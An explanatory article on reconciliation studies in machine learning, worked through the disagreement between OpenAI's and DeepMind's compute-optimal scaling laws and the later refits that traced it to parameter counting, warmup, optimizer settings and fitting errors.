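# Reconciliation studies in machine learning and how far single empirical findings can be trusted

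## What a reconciliation study is

OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 gave different advice on how large a language model should be for a given amount of computing. Later researchers traced the disagreement to small choices of method, such as which parts of the model each team had counted towards its size. Machine learning produces a fair number of conflicts like this because its experiments have many adjustable settings, and two careful teams can choose different ones without realising that the choice decides the result.

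A reconciliation study explains why two findings conflict by identifying the differences in method that produce the gap. Both measurements may be accurate for their own setups, in which case the mistake was to draw a general rule from one of them.

### How it differs from other checks

Reproduction means running the same analysis again, with the same data and code, to see whether it gives the same result, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues used the released code and data to try to reproduce four experiments on XGBoost, a popular program for making predictions from tables of data. They finished two within their 40-hour limit. Neither gave exactly the published numbers, but both supported the published conclusion. A finding can be wrong even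 if it is reproduced successfully, because rerunning code with an unnoticed error gives the same wrong number.

Replication means studying the same question with new data. In machine learning that often means new training runs, since the runs are the data behind a claim about a training method. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) mentions a 2018 team that repeated recent results in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and found that the scale of the rewards and the random numbers used in each run changed how large the improvements appeared. The National Academies point out that one failed replication does not refute a claim, because the new study may differ from the old in some way that nobody controlled.

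Robustness analysis keeps the data and varies the choices that another reasonable analyst might have made differently. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses landed within a narrow band around the original result, but 74% reached the same conclusion and 2% reached the opposite one. The project was part of SCORE, a programme that tested social-science papers for reproducibility, robustness and replicability. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately and 49% of 164 replicated. The three measures were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

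Machine learning researchers don't use terms like "robustness" and "replication" consistently. If a second team rewrites a method's code from scratch and runs it on the original data, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls this robustness, while *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* calls it replication. It is therefore safer to go by what the second team changed than by the term it used.

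A reconciliation study looks for the cause of a disagreement between findings, whereas all of these checks only establish whether findings agree. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) did this for the conflict over model size in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 training runs. Their study is a good example of the method.

### The vocabulary of training and scaling

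A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count, N, is the usual measure of the model's size. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For language models, C is roughly 6 times N times D, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text, calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

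*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how models change with scale, 45 of which quantified the trend with a power law. A power law has the form y = axᵏ, where k is the exponent, so multiplying x by ten multiplies y by 10ᵏ from any starting point. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + k log x, a straight line with slope k. Researchers therefore plot such data on log-log axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount, and read the exponent off the slope. A scaling law is a formula of this general kind that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

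A modest difference in an exponent produces a growing difference in the best model size as compute increases. If the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the best model 10 times as large. If the exponent is 0.75, it becomes about 32 times as large. After a second hundredfold increase, the two rules differ by a factor of ten.

Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses for training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much data goes into each update). A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting values of the parameters. Running the same recipe with another seed gives a somewhat different outcome. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that single-seed results remain common even though they can reverse a conclusion,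 and recommends at least five seeds on small and medium benchmarks and at least three where runs need more compute.

A baseline is the existing method, or the untrained model, that researchers compare a new result with. A weak baseline makes the new result look better than it is. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Melis, Dyer and Blunsom beat more recent designs with LSTMs, an older type of language network, after properly applying the standard safeguards against overfitting.

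A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. The usual interval accounts only for chance variation. If a team miscounts a model's parameters, the error shifts the whole interval, so two studies can each report a narrow interval that excludes the other's estimate.

Extrapolation means using a fitted trend to predict outside the range of the measurements. People usually want a scaling law for this purpose. But in most of the papers Li and colleagues surveyed, the largest model trained has fewer than one billion parameters, and researchers don't agree on how far beyond its data a fit stays accurate.

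### The procedure

Call the two conflicting results finding A and finding B. The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Reproduce finding A in one's own setup. Porian and colleagues matched OpenAI's main training settings and got an exponent of 0.835 for the growth of the best model size with compute, near the 0.88 that OpenAI had published. Without this step, any later shift might come from some feature of the new setup that neither original study shared.
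2. List the ways in which study B differed.
3. Change those differences one at a time and measure again after each change. This is where plausible guesses fail. DeepMind's researchers had suspected one particular setting, the schedule by which the learning rate declines, and changing it moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571.
4. Check that the result arrives at finding B. Three other corrections together brought the exponent to 0.497, against DeepMind's 0.5.
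5. Test a prediction that only this explanation makes. OpenAI's team had also published a second exponent, 0.73, after adjusting on paper for a poor choice of batch size. If Porian and colleagues had the right account, then tuning the batch size and related settings, while leaving the other two faults in place, should give about the same figure. It gave 0.717.

They also trained one larger model, with 901 million parameters, and its loss matched the trend they had predicted. This result supports their corrected scaling law more than it supports their explanation of why the two laboratories disagreed.

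Many attempts at a reconciliation study would fail at the reproduction step. In a 2025 paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. Seven of the remaining papers came with both code and data, and the team reproduced six of them (86%) at least in part. Of the 15 that came with data alone, they reproduced five (33%). Poorly documented or incomplete code did not visibly hurt the team's chances, as long as they could read some of it. But the reproduction failed in all five cases where the dataset online did not match the one in the paper.

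The gap is striking, but the sample is small. The exact 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 42% to over 99% for the papers with code and from 12% to 62% for those without. Some slow cases also counted as failures because of the 40-hour limit, and researchers who share their code may be more careful in other respects.

Newer evidence supports this. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent for each group of papers succeeded on 41% of those whose authors had released code, data and the trained model, 27% of those where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% of those where it had to write the code. Stronger agents existed, so the drop between groups matters more than the percentages themselves. Independent reproductions can also contradict each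 other. At a 2026 event described in Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants with coding agents examined 2,226 conference papers, and separate teams got conflicting results on 242 of them.

Listing the differences is hard because papers leave out details and code does not always do what the paper describes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues ran an automated audit of 100 papers and found 609 discrepancies in the 87 that had retrievable code. Human researchers checked 120 of the audit's findings and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not describe how they counted parameters or training compute, which are among the most basic quantities in scaling research. Hughes (2026) observes in *Training AI Scientists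 to Replicate Research* that some of these details come to light only when somebody tries to repeat the work. This is a practical reason to reproduce finding A before listing the differences.

### Order effects and rival explanations

The credit each change gets can depend on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test. A better prompt alone raises the score to 50, as does a corrected answer key alone, and the two together raise it to 80. Whichever change is made first gets credit for 10 points, and the second gets credit for 30.

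In the model-size case, the order of the corrections has only a small effect. By Porian and colleagues' figures, tuning the batch size and related settings lowers the exponent by 0.118 when it comes before the other two corrections (from 0.835 to 0.717) and by 0.105 when it comes after them (from 0.602 to 0.497). The difference is smaller than the width of the confidence interval on the starting value. Researchers can check for order effects by running every combination of changes, eight for a set of three, but each combination may need its own set of training runs, and few budgets would cover them all.

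Errors can also cancel. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's setup, poor settings made the loss of small models look too high, and an incomplete count made their compute look too low. These errors nearly offset each other, so the curve of best loss against compute looked almost the same before and after all the corrections. The recommended model sizes changed greatly, however, and comparing only the loss curves would have missed this.

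More than one explanation may fit a discrepancy. Pearce and Song, working independently at about the same time as Porian and colleagues, also blamed the way OpenAI had counted compute, but they did not identify one of the other causes that Porian and colleagues found. Pearce and Song's reproduction of OpenAI's result gave an exponent close to the adjusted 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88. The two accounts overlap a good deal but differ on the size of the discrepancy to be explained.

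Fitted curves have the same problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard scaling law to four published sets of training runs by the usual method, then searched for other versions of the law that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of that spread arises because the usual method stops short of the best available fit, and a better search can remove it. The rest remains because the runs don't determine a single fit. On a synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits with errors within 1% of the smallest possible whose compute predictions differed by a factor of about 75. Choosing between those two would take a much larger run, not further analysis of the existing ones.

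## How model size should grow with compute

A fixed amount of compute can be used to train a larger model or to train on more text, and doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can train on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of training data as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that both should grow as about C^0.50. DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla, and researchers now use that name for the rule as well.

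Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 times as much compute. Under OpenAI's rule, it should make its model about 155 times as large and train it on about 6.5 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, it should multiply both model size and tokens by about 32. The number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of 24 under OpenAI's rule and stays at about 20 under the Chinchilla rule.

Several of the largest models of the time followed OpenAI's advice. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) on 270 billion. That is between half a token and two tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues say the rule also influenced the size of BLOOM and OPT. Gopher was still smaller than the formula recommends for its compute, which is nearly 500 billion parameters, assuming the batch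 size that OpenAI's team considered a good compromise between speed and efficiency.

DeepMind's team then used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size and data. In a smaller test that held more fixed, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOPs each, using the same batch size and learning rate. The models had 2.80 billion and 4.74 billion parameters, each close to the size that one of the two rules recommended. The smaller one ended with the lower loss.

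So by 2022 there was good evidence about which rule to use. Nobody had shown why OpenAI's team had arrived at the other one.

### How the two teams got their exponents

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Most runs used the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens per update, and the same learning rate schedule, with the rate rising for 3,000 updates and then falling slowly to zero at update 250,000. For each amount of compute, the team looked for the model that had reached the lowest loss.

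This gave the raw exponent of 0.88. The adjustment that lowered it to 0.73 allows for the waste of spending half a million tokens per update on weak models. It relies on a critical batch size, B_crit, beyond which extra tokens in each update bring diminishing returns. The team estimated it at 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens, so it rises as the loss L falls. For a run with batch size B, the compute that would have reached the same loss with very small batches is then

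C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit).

By this formula, a run that ended at a loss of 5 could have used about 6.6 times less compute, and a run that ended at a loss of 3 only about 1.5 times less. The runs that used the least compute ended at the highest losses, so the correction moves them furthest to the left on a graph of model size against compute, which makes the line through the points flatter. OpenAI's team recommended the adjusted exponent, and DeepMind's team compared their own results with it.

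Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods. In the most direct one, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and plotted loss against model size. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't make full use of the data and a model that is too large is trained on too little of it. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49. Reading the lowest losses off complete training curves gave an exponent of 0.50. Fitting a formula for the loss gave 0.46, though that fit had problems that the next section covers.

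DeepMind's team blamed the disagreement mainly on the learning-rate schedule. A model's loss drops noticeably as the learning rate declines towards the end of training. OpenAI's schedule lasted about 131 billion tokens, so a loss measured after 5 billion came when the learning rate had hardly begun to fall. A run planned for 5 billion tokens would have reached a lower loss. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, and the team thought this had helped push the result towards larger models. They also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters and that the trend bends slightly with scale.

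They did show that a badly matched schedule raises the loss. But such a schedule may not change the best model size, since it could raise the loss of every model at a given budget by about the same amount.

### Retracing the gap in training runs

Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, at budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They found the model size with the lowest loss at each budget much as DeepMind's team had, and repeated the whole sequence of experiments on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

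| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's settings reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

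If model size and data should grow in equal proportion, the best number of tokens per parameter should be the same at every compute budget. In the last column, this number varies by a factor of almost 200 in the first row and hardly at all in the last row.

The output layer of a language model gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, here about 50,000 tokens. It holds 94% of the parameters that Porian and colleagues count in their smallest model and 8% in their largest. OpenAI's team left it out of both model size and compute. They excluded embeddings because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. In their models the output layer probably used the same matrix as the embedding table, so they excluded it too. But looking up a token in the table takes almost no arithmetic, whereas scoring the whole vocabulary takes a large matrix multiplication for every token.

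Leaving out this layer divides both the size and the compute of the smallest model by about 16 but barely changes those of the largest. On log-log axes, the lower end of the line moves down and left by equal amounts, while the upper end hardly moves. This makes a line whose true slope is 0.5 steeper.

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. OpenAI used 3,000 warmup updates, which took 1.57 billion tokens however small the model. Once the output layer counts towards compute, the smallest budget in the study covers only about 400 million tokens even on the smallest model, so training would stop a quarter of the way through warmup. At low budgets, unusually small models therefore did better because they could train on more tokens and reach a useful learning rate. The long warmup stops being a handicap at higher budgets, so the best size rises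 too quickly as compute grows. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters. The exact length matters little. For a model with 108 million parameters, warmups from a quarter of that length to eight times that length gave losses between 3.528 and 3.546.

Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind had suspected was the cause, turned out to have only a small effect. The best runs in the study all ended within 10 billion tokens, and by that point OpenAI's schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. The compute-limited runs in OpenAI's setup therefore had practically no decay, as DeepMind's team had said. But when Porian and colleagues gave each run its own schedule, falling to 1% of the peak by the final token, most of the remaining gap was still there. When they then removed decay altogether and tuned the other settings, the gap closed and they got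 the Chinchilla exponent.

Decay is still useful because it lowers the loss, especially at larger budgets. It seems to help the different model sizes at a given budget about equally, which would explain why the model size with the lowest loss hardly changes.

DeepMind's explanation could be read more generously, since a "learning rate schedule" includes warmup as well as decay, and warmup did matter. Porian and colleagues think this reading is less likely, because the experiment DeepMind's team offered in support varied only the decay.

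The final correction was to the optimizer's settings. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters trains on 100 million tokens, or about 200 updates at OpenAI's batch size. That is probably too few to train it well. As with the long warmup, a smaller model that gets more updates then does better at low budgets, which makes the line steeper. From a sweep of 642 runs, Porian and colleagues derived rules for setting the batch size and learning rate by model size. Their smallest model needed batches of about 41,000 tokens and their largest about 1.3 million. Small batches also required a change to β₂, which controls how far back the optimizer AdamW averages squared gradients, because that average is too noisy at the usual value of 0.95.

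All three faults make the best model look too small at low budgets, and their effect shrinks as models grow. OpenAI's line was therefore too low at its lower end, which made it too steep, and anyone who extended it to the scale of GPT-3 overestimated the best model size.

In this study, the team tuned its settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. This could have biased the result toward Chinchilla's. Using losses recorded partway through the sweep, the team estimated that tuning separately for every ratio would move the exponent by less than 0.032, away from OpenAI's. That is reassuring, but the estimate covers only small models. The study's largest compute budget was also about a hundredth of the largest in DeepMind's valley experiments.

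Another discrepancy is unresolved. On OpenWebText2, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek got an exponent of 0.578, while Porian and colleagues got 0.518. DeepSeek attributes its higher exponent to the quality of the text, but Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through the same text more than once.

### Deriving the gap from published formulas

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated the exponent OpenAI's team would have measured, given how that team counted parameters and how small its models were.

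The derivation starts with the relation between the two counts. Call the non-embedding parameters N and the total T. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has about 12ld² non-embedding parameters, where l is the number of layers and d is the width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). If models of all sizes keep the same proportions, with d/l equal to a constant r, then N = (12/r)d³. Width therefore grows as the cube root of N. The embedding table needs d numbers for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary, or vd in all, so

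T = N + ωN^(1/3), where ω = v(r/12)^(1/3).

A fit to the sizes of DeepMind's models gives ω ≈ 47,500. Fitting the power as well gives 0.34, very close to one third. For a model with a billion non-embedding parameters, the embedding table adds about 5% to the parameter count. At 10 million it doubles the count, and at 100,000 it is 22 times as large as the rest of the model.

The next ingredient is the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their losses:

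L = E + A/T^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. A/T^α shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^β shrinks as the data grows. For a fixed compute budget C = 6TD, the loss is lowest where αA/T^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6T) gives T ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), an exact power law with an exponent near 0.5.

OpenAI's team in effect held 6ND fixed instead. Substituting N + ωN^(1/3) for T and minimising again gives a curve on log-log axes where there used to be a straight line. Its slope g at any point follows from

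1/g = 1 − (1/β)(x + 1/9)/(x + 1/3) + ((1 + α)/β)(x + 1/3)/(x + 1), where x = N^(2/3)/ω.

For very large models, the slope approaches β/(α + β), as before. For very small ones, it approaches β/(α/3 + β), because total size then grows only as the cube root of N. With the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a corrected fit to DeepMind's data, these limits are 0.51 and 0.76. As models grow, the slope first rises from 0.76 to nearly 1, at about two million parameters, then falls toward 0.51.

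The slope of a straight line fitted to part of this curve depends on which part it covers. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models spanning OpenAI's range of sizes and fitted a power law to the best of them. They got an exponent of 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones, compared with OpenAI's 0.73.

Errors in counting parameters change the fitted exponent mainly when they are proportionally larger for small models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately altered the parameter counts of DeepMind's models and refitted the formula each time. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponent α almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number, up to about 40 million, produced values of α from 0.199 to 0.481.

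As a check, Pearce and Song also trained five small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, and analysed the same runs twice. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and counting only the non-embedding ones gave 0.74.

They also tested the learning-rate schedule. The exponent was 0.46 with OpenAI's kind of schedule and 0.49 with DeepMind's, a change in the opposite direction from what DeepMind's team had expected. Using one learning rate for every model, instead of the best one for each, raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58. The models were tiny and saw only 16 tokens of context at a time, so the results are more useful as support for the algebra than as measurements of the exponent.

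### Dividing the credit

Both studies find that the same matrix was missing from the parameter count, though Pearce and Song call it the embedding parameters and Porian and colleagues call it the last layer. They disagree about how much of the gap it explains. In Porian and colleagues' training runs, the exponent fell by 0.338. Counting the output layer accounts for 0.129 of that and the warmup for 0.104. The remaining 0.105 comes from the optimizer settings and a small contribution from learning-rate decay, which the final setup dropped. Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap to the count, combined with the small size of the models.

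Part of the disagreement arises because Porian and colleagues start from an exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song start from 0.73. OpenAI's team had already corrected for batch size to get from 0.88 to 0.73, so an explanation of 0.73 shouldn't have to rely much on optimizer tuning.

Porian and colleagues reproduced the adjusted figure with a long warmup and with the output layer left out of the count. Pearce and Song reached 0.74 to 0.78 from the missing layer alone. If they are right, there is almost nothing left for the warmup to explain. Neither study ran an experiment with tuned settings, a short warmup and the output layer left out of the count across OpenAI's full range of sizes, which would show how much of the 0.73 is due to the count.

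The range of sizes matters because omitting the layer distorts the results most for the smallest models. The change in counting moved the exponent by 0.25 in Pearce and Song's experiment, where every model had fewer than five million parameters, and by about half as much in Porian and colleagues' runs. OpenAI's smallest model had only 768 non-embedding parameters, so the count may well have mattered more there than in the reproduction. However, the simulation applies the Chinchilla formula to models far smaller than the 44 million parameters of the smallest model used to fit it. The explanation based on training runs is better supported overall because it covers both of OpenAI's exponents and rests on direct measurements of each cause, but the exact share it assigns to each cause is specific to the range of model sizes in those runs.

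For choosing a model size, the two studies agree that the exponent is close to 0.5, that the output layer belongs in the count, and that DeepMind's rule was correct, though it was wrong about the role of decay. Researchers still use the rule as a default. For example, in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) train at 20 tokens per total parameter and include the output layer in their compute.

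The rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use therefore often train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best model size grew a little more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so the exponent of 0.50 may be slightly too high for very large models.

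### How fast the loss falls

The results in the same two papers also appear to disagree, by a factor of about three, on how quickly loss improves with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as C^−0.057, or as C^−0.050 after their batch-size adjustment. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues implies an exponent of about 0.155, or 0.178 with the corrected constants.

Most of the difference between the two exponents arises because they describe different quantities. OpenAI's team fitted a power law to the whole loss, while the Chinchilla exponent applies to L − E, the loss that remains after subtracting the irreducible part. With DeepMind's estimate of 1.69 for E, a model with a loss of 3 has a reducible loss of 1.31, or 44% of the total. If the reducible loss shrinks with an exponent of 0.155, the total loss shrinks at that point with an exponent of 0.44 × 0.155, or about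 0.068, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

Pearce and Song made the full comparison by simulation. They generated losses from the Chinchilla formula, counted only non-embedding compute, kept to OpenAI's model sizes and fitted a power law with no irreducible term. The exponents were 0.066 and 0.069 for the two sets of constants. Pearce and Song also found that OpenAI's simpler formula fits well under these conditions, which may be why its team saw no need for another term. Leaving out the output layer makes small models appear to use less compute than they do, which helps hide the bend in the loss curve that an irreducible loss would otherwise produce.

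Over a moderate range of compute, the two formulas give nearly the same forecast. Starting from a loss of 3, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 2.12 under OpenAI's formula with an exponent of 0.050, and to 2.14 under DeepMind's with 0.155. After a millionfold increase, the forecasts are 1.50 and 1.84. The 1.50 forecast is below DeepMind's estimate of the irreducible loss, so no model could reach it if that estimate is about right.

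Kaplan and colleagues knew their trend had to level off eventually. They calculated that the trend would conflict with their own law for limited data at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Megatron-Turing NLG used about that much compute roughly two years later.

Subtracting the irreducible loss doesn't fully settle the exponent. When Porian and colleagues fitted a curve with an irreducible term to their own tuned runs, they got about 0.1, twice OpenAI's figure but well below 0.155. The irreducible loss can't be observed directly, and the best-fitting exponent depends on the estimate used.

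## How precise the Chinchilla fit is

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for the best model size in three ways, which gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The 0.46 came from the loss formula and had by far the narrowest confidence interval, but two mistakes had affected it. Correcting them brings it into line with the other two estimates. Later refits still leave the exponent close to one half, but the other quantities people take from the formula are much less certain.

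### The formula and the three estimates

With N now standing for all of a model's parameters, the loss formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Researchers choose the five constants E, A, B, α and β so that the formula matches the losses of their training runs. Written out in full, the best model size for a budget C is then

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The exponent therefore depends only on α and β. The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on A and B, through G:

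D/N = (1/G²)(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget, which is the assumption behind the Chinchilla rule. If β is smaller than α, the ratio rises with compute.

DeepMind's team published a range for each of its three estimates: 0.488 to 0.502 from the training curves, 0.462 to 0.534 from the curves of loss against model size at fixed compute budgets, and only 0.454 to 0.455 from the formula. For the second estimate, the team fitted parabolas to find the lowest point of each curve. Each range covers the middle 80% of the estimates from 100 refits, each to a random 80% of the data.

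For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, while the training curves gave 67 billion. The main cause of this gap was a fault in the fitting. DeepMind's team had offered a different explanation, which was plausible. Their fitting procedure gives less weight to runs that fit badly, which were mostly low-compute runs, and the best model size seemed to grow more slowly among the high-compute runs.

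### Refitting the published data

DeepMind had published its losses only as a graph, which showed runs as coloured dots. A dot's position gave the model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data for the 245 runs in the graph, out of more than 400 in total. They left out five that had trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses, then fitted the formula to the other 240.

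| Constant | DeepMind's value | Refitted value | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The refitted exponent agrees with DeepMind's other two methods, and its standard error shows that DeepMind's published interval was far too narrow. The standard error is 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 2,500 times the refit's 240 runs. That is about 600,000 runs, whereas DeepMind probably used fewer than 500.

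DeepMind's constants also imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. For Gopher's compute budget, the refitted constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. This is close to Chinchilla's actual 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

Following the faulty formula would have done less harm than these numbers suggest. According to the refitted constants, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's budget would end with a loss only 0.0035 above the lowest possible, equivalent to wasting about 12% of the compute. Loss changes very little near the best model size, so a laboratory can miss that size by a wide margin without much harm. This also makes the best size hard to measure exactly.

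### The two mistakes

A program fits the formula by adjusting its constants step by step to minimize the total error over all the runs. DeepMind's team had used the average error instead. This doesn't change which constants are best, but it makes every slope in the search several hundred times smaller. The program was set to stop when further steps seemed to bring too little improvement, and with such small slopes it stopped before it reached the minimum. After the first version of *Chinchilla Scaling* came out, one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this.

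Early stopping also explains the narrow interval. DeepMind's team used the same program to refit the formula to random samples of the runs. Each time, the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the refits nearly all agreed.

The other mistake was to round β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper. The more exact value appears in a comment in the paper's source file. This small difference matters because β is the exponent of a very large number. For 10¹¹ tokens, D^0.2849 is about 1,361 and D^0.28 is about 1,202. The data term B/D^β is 0.302 with the exact value and 0.342 with the rounded one, so rounding makes it 13% too large and raises the predicted loss by 0.04. DeepMind's team also rounded α, from 0.3392 to 0.34, but this changes the model term by less than 2% even at 10 billion parameters.

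Restoring the missing digits closes about 87% of the gap in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, between the published constants and the refitted ones, so rounding explains most of the poor fit. But early stopping explains most of the error in the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. For Gopher's budget, the rounded constants give about 93 tokens per parameter, the unrounded ones 59, and the refitted ones 18.

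Reading losses from colours could have introduced errors. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, checked this with a different figure from DeepMind's paper, in which the height of each point gives the loss. Their program reads the coordinates stored in the file to three or four significant figures. From 115 runs, they got an exponent of about 0.50 and an interval about 0.045 wide. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit. This differs in detail from the explanation DeepMind's author gave, but in both accounts the refits end close to where they start. The check rules out colour-reading as the reason for the wide interval, but it adds little independent evidence about the exponent because it uses DeepMind's runs.

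### How a few runs change the answer

The five runs that the Epoch AI team excluded strongly affect the constants. Including them raises β to 0.452 and B to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650 on B. *Chinchilla Scaling* lists the exponent for this fit as 0.512, but the α and β in the same table imply 0.567.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same constants from 217 of DeepMind's runs, all with budgets below 10²¹ FLOPs. The exponent was 0.567, or 0.557 with other ways of measuring the error. The similarity suggests that a few runs with very little data are responsible. Leaving out the largest budgets may also have contributed, since DeepMind's team found that the trend flattens slightly at high compute.

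The size and ratio in the last three rows of this table follow from the constants of each fit.

| Fit to DeepMind's runs | Exponent | Best size for Gopher's budget | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 67 billion | 22 |
| Formula, unrounded constants | 0.46 | 40 billion | 59 |
| Formula, refitted to 240 runs | 0.51 | 72 billion | 18 |
| Formula, refitted to 217 runs below 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.57 | 124 billion | 6 |

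The exponent is within about 0.07 of one half in every row, well below OpenAI's 0.73. The recommended number of tokens per parameter varies almost tenfold because it depends on A and B, which the runs determine poorly. Gopher's budget is also nearly 200 times the largest in DeepMind's valley experiments, so small differences between the fits can become large at that budget.

Chinchilla's success doesn't show which ratio is best, because at that scale DeepMind's team could compare only Chinchilla, with 20 tokens per parameter, and Gopher, with about one. They didn't train a model at six tokens per parameter. The best evidence for 20 comes from the training curves and valleys, and from Porian and colleagues' separate runs, which gave 14 to 16 at much smaller compute budgets.

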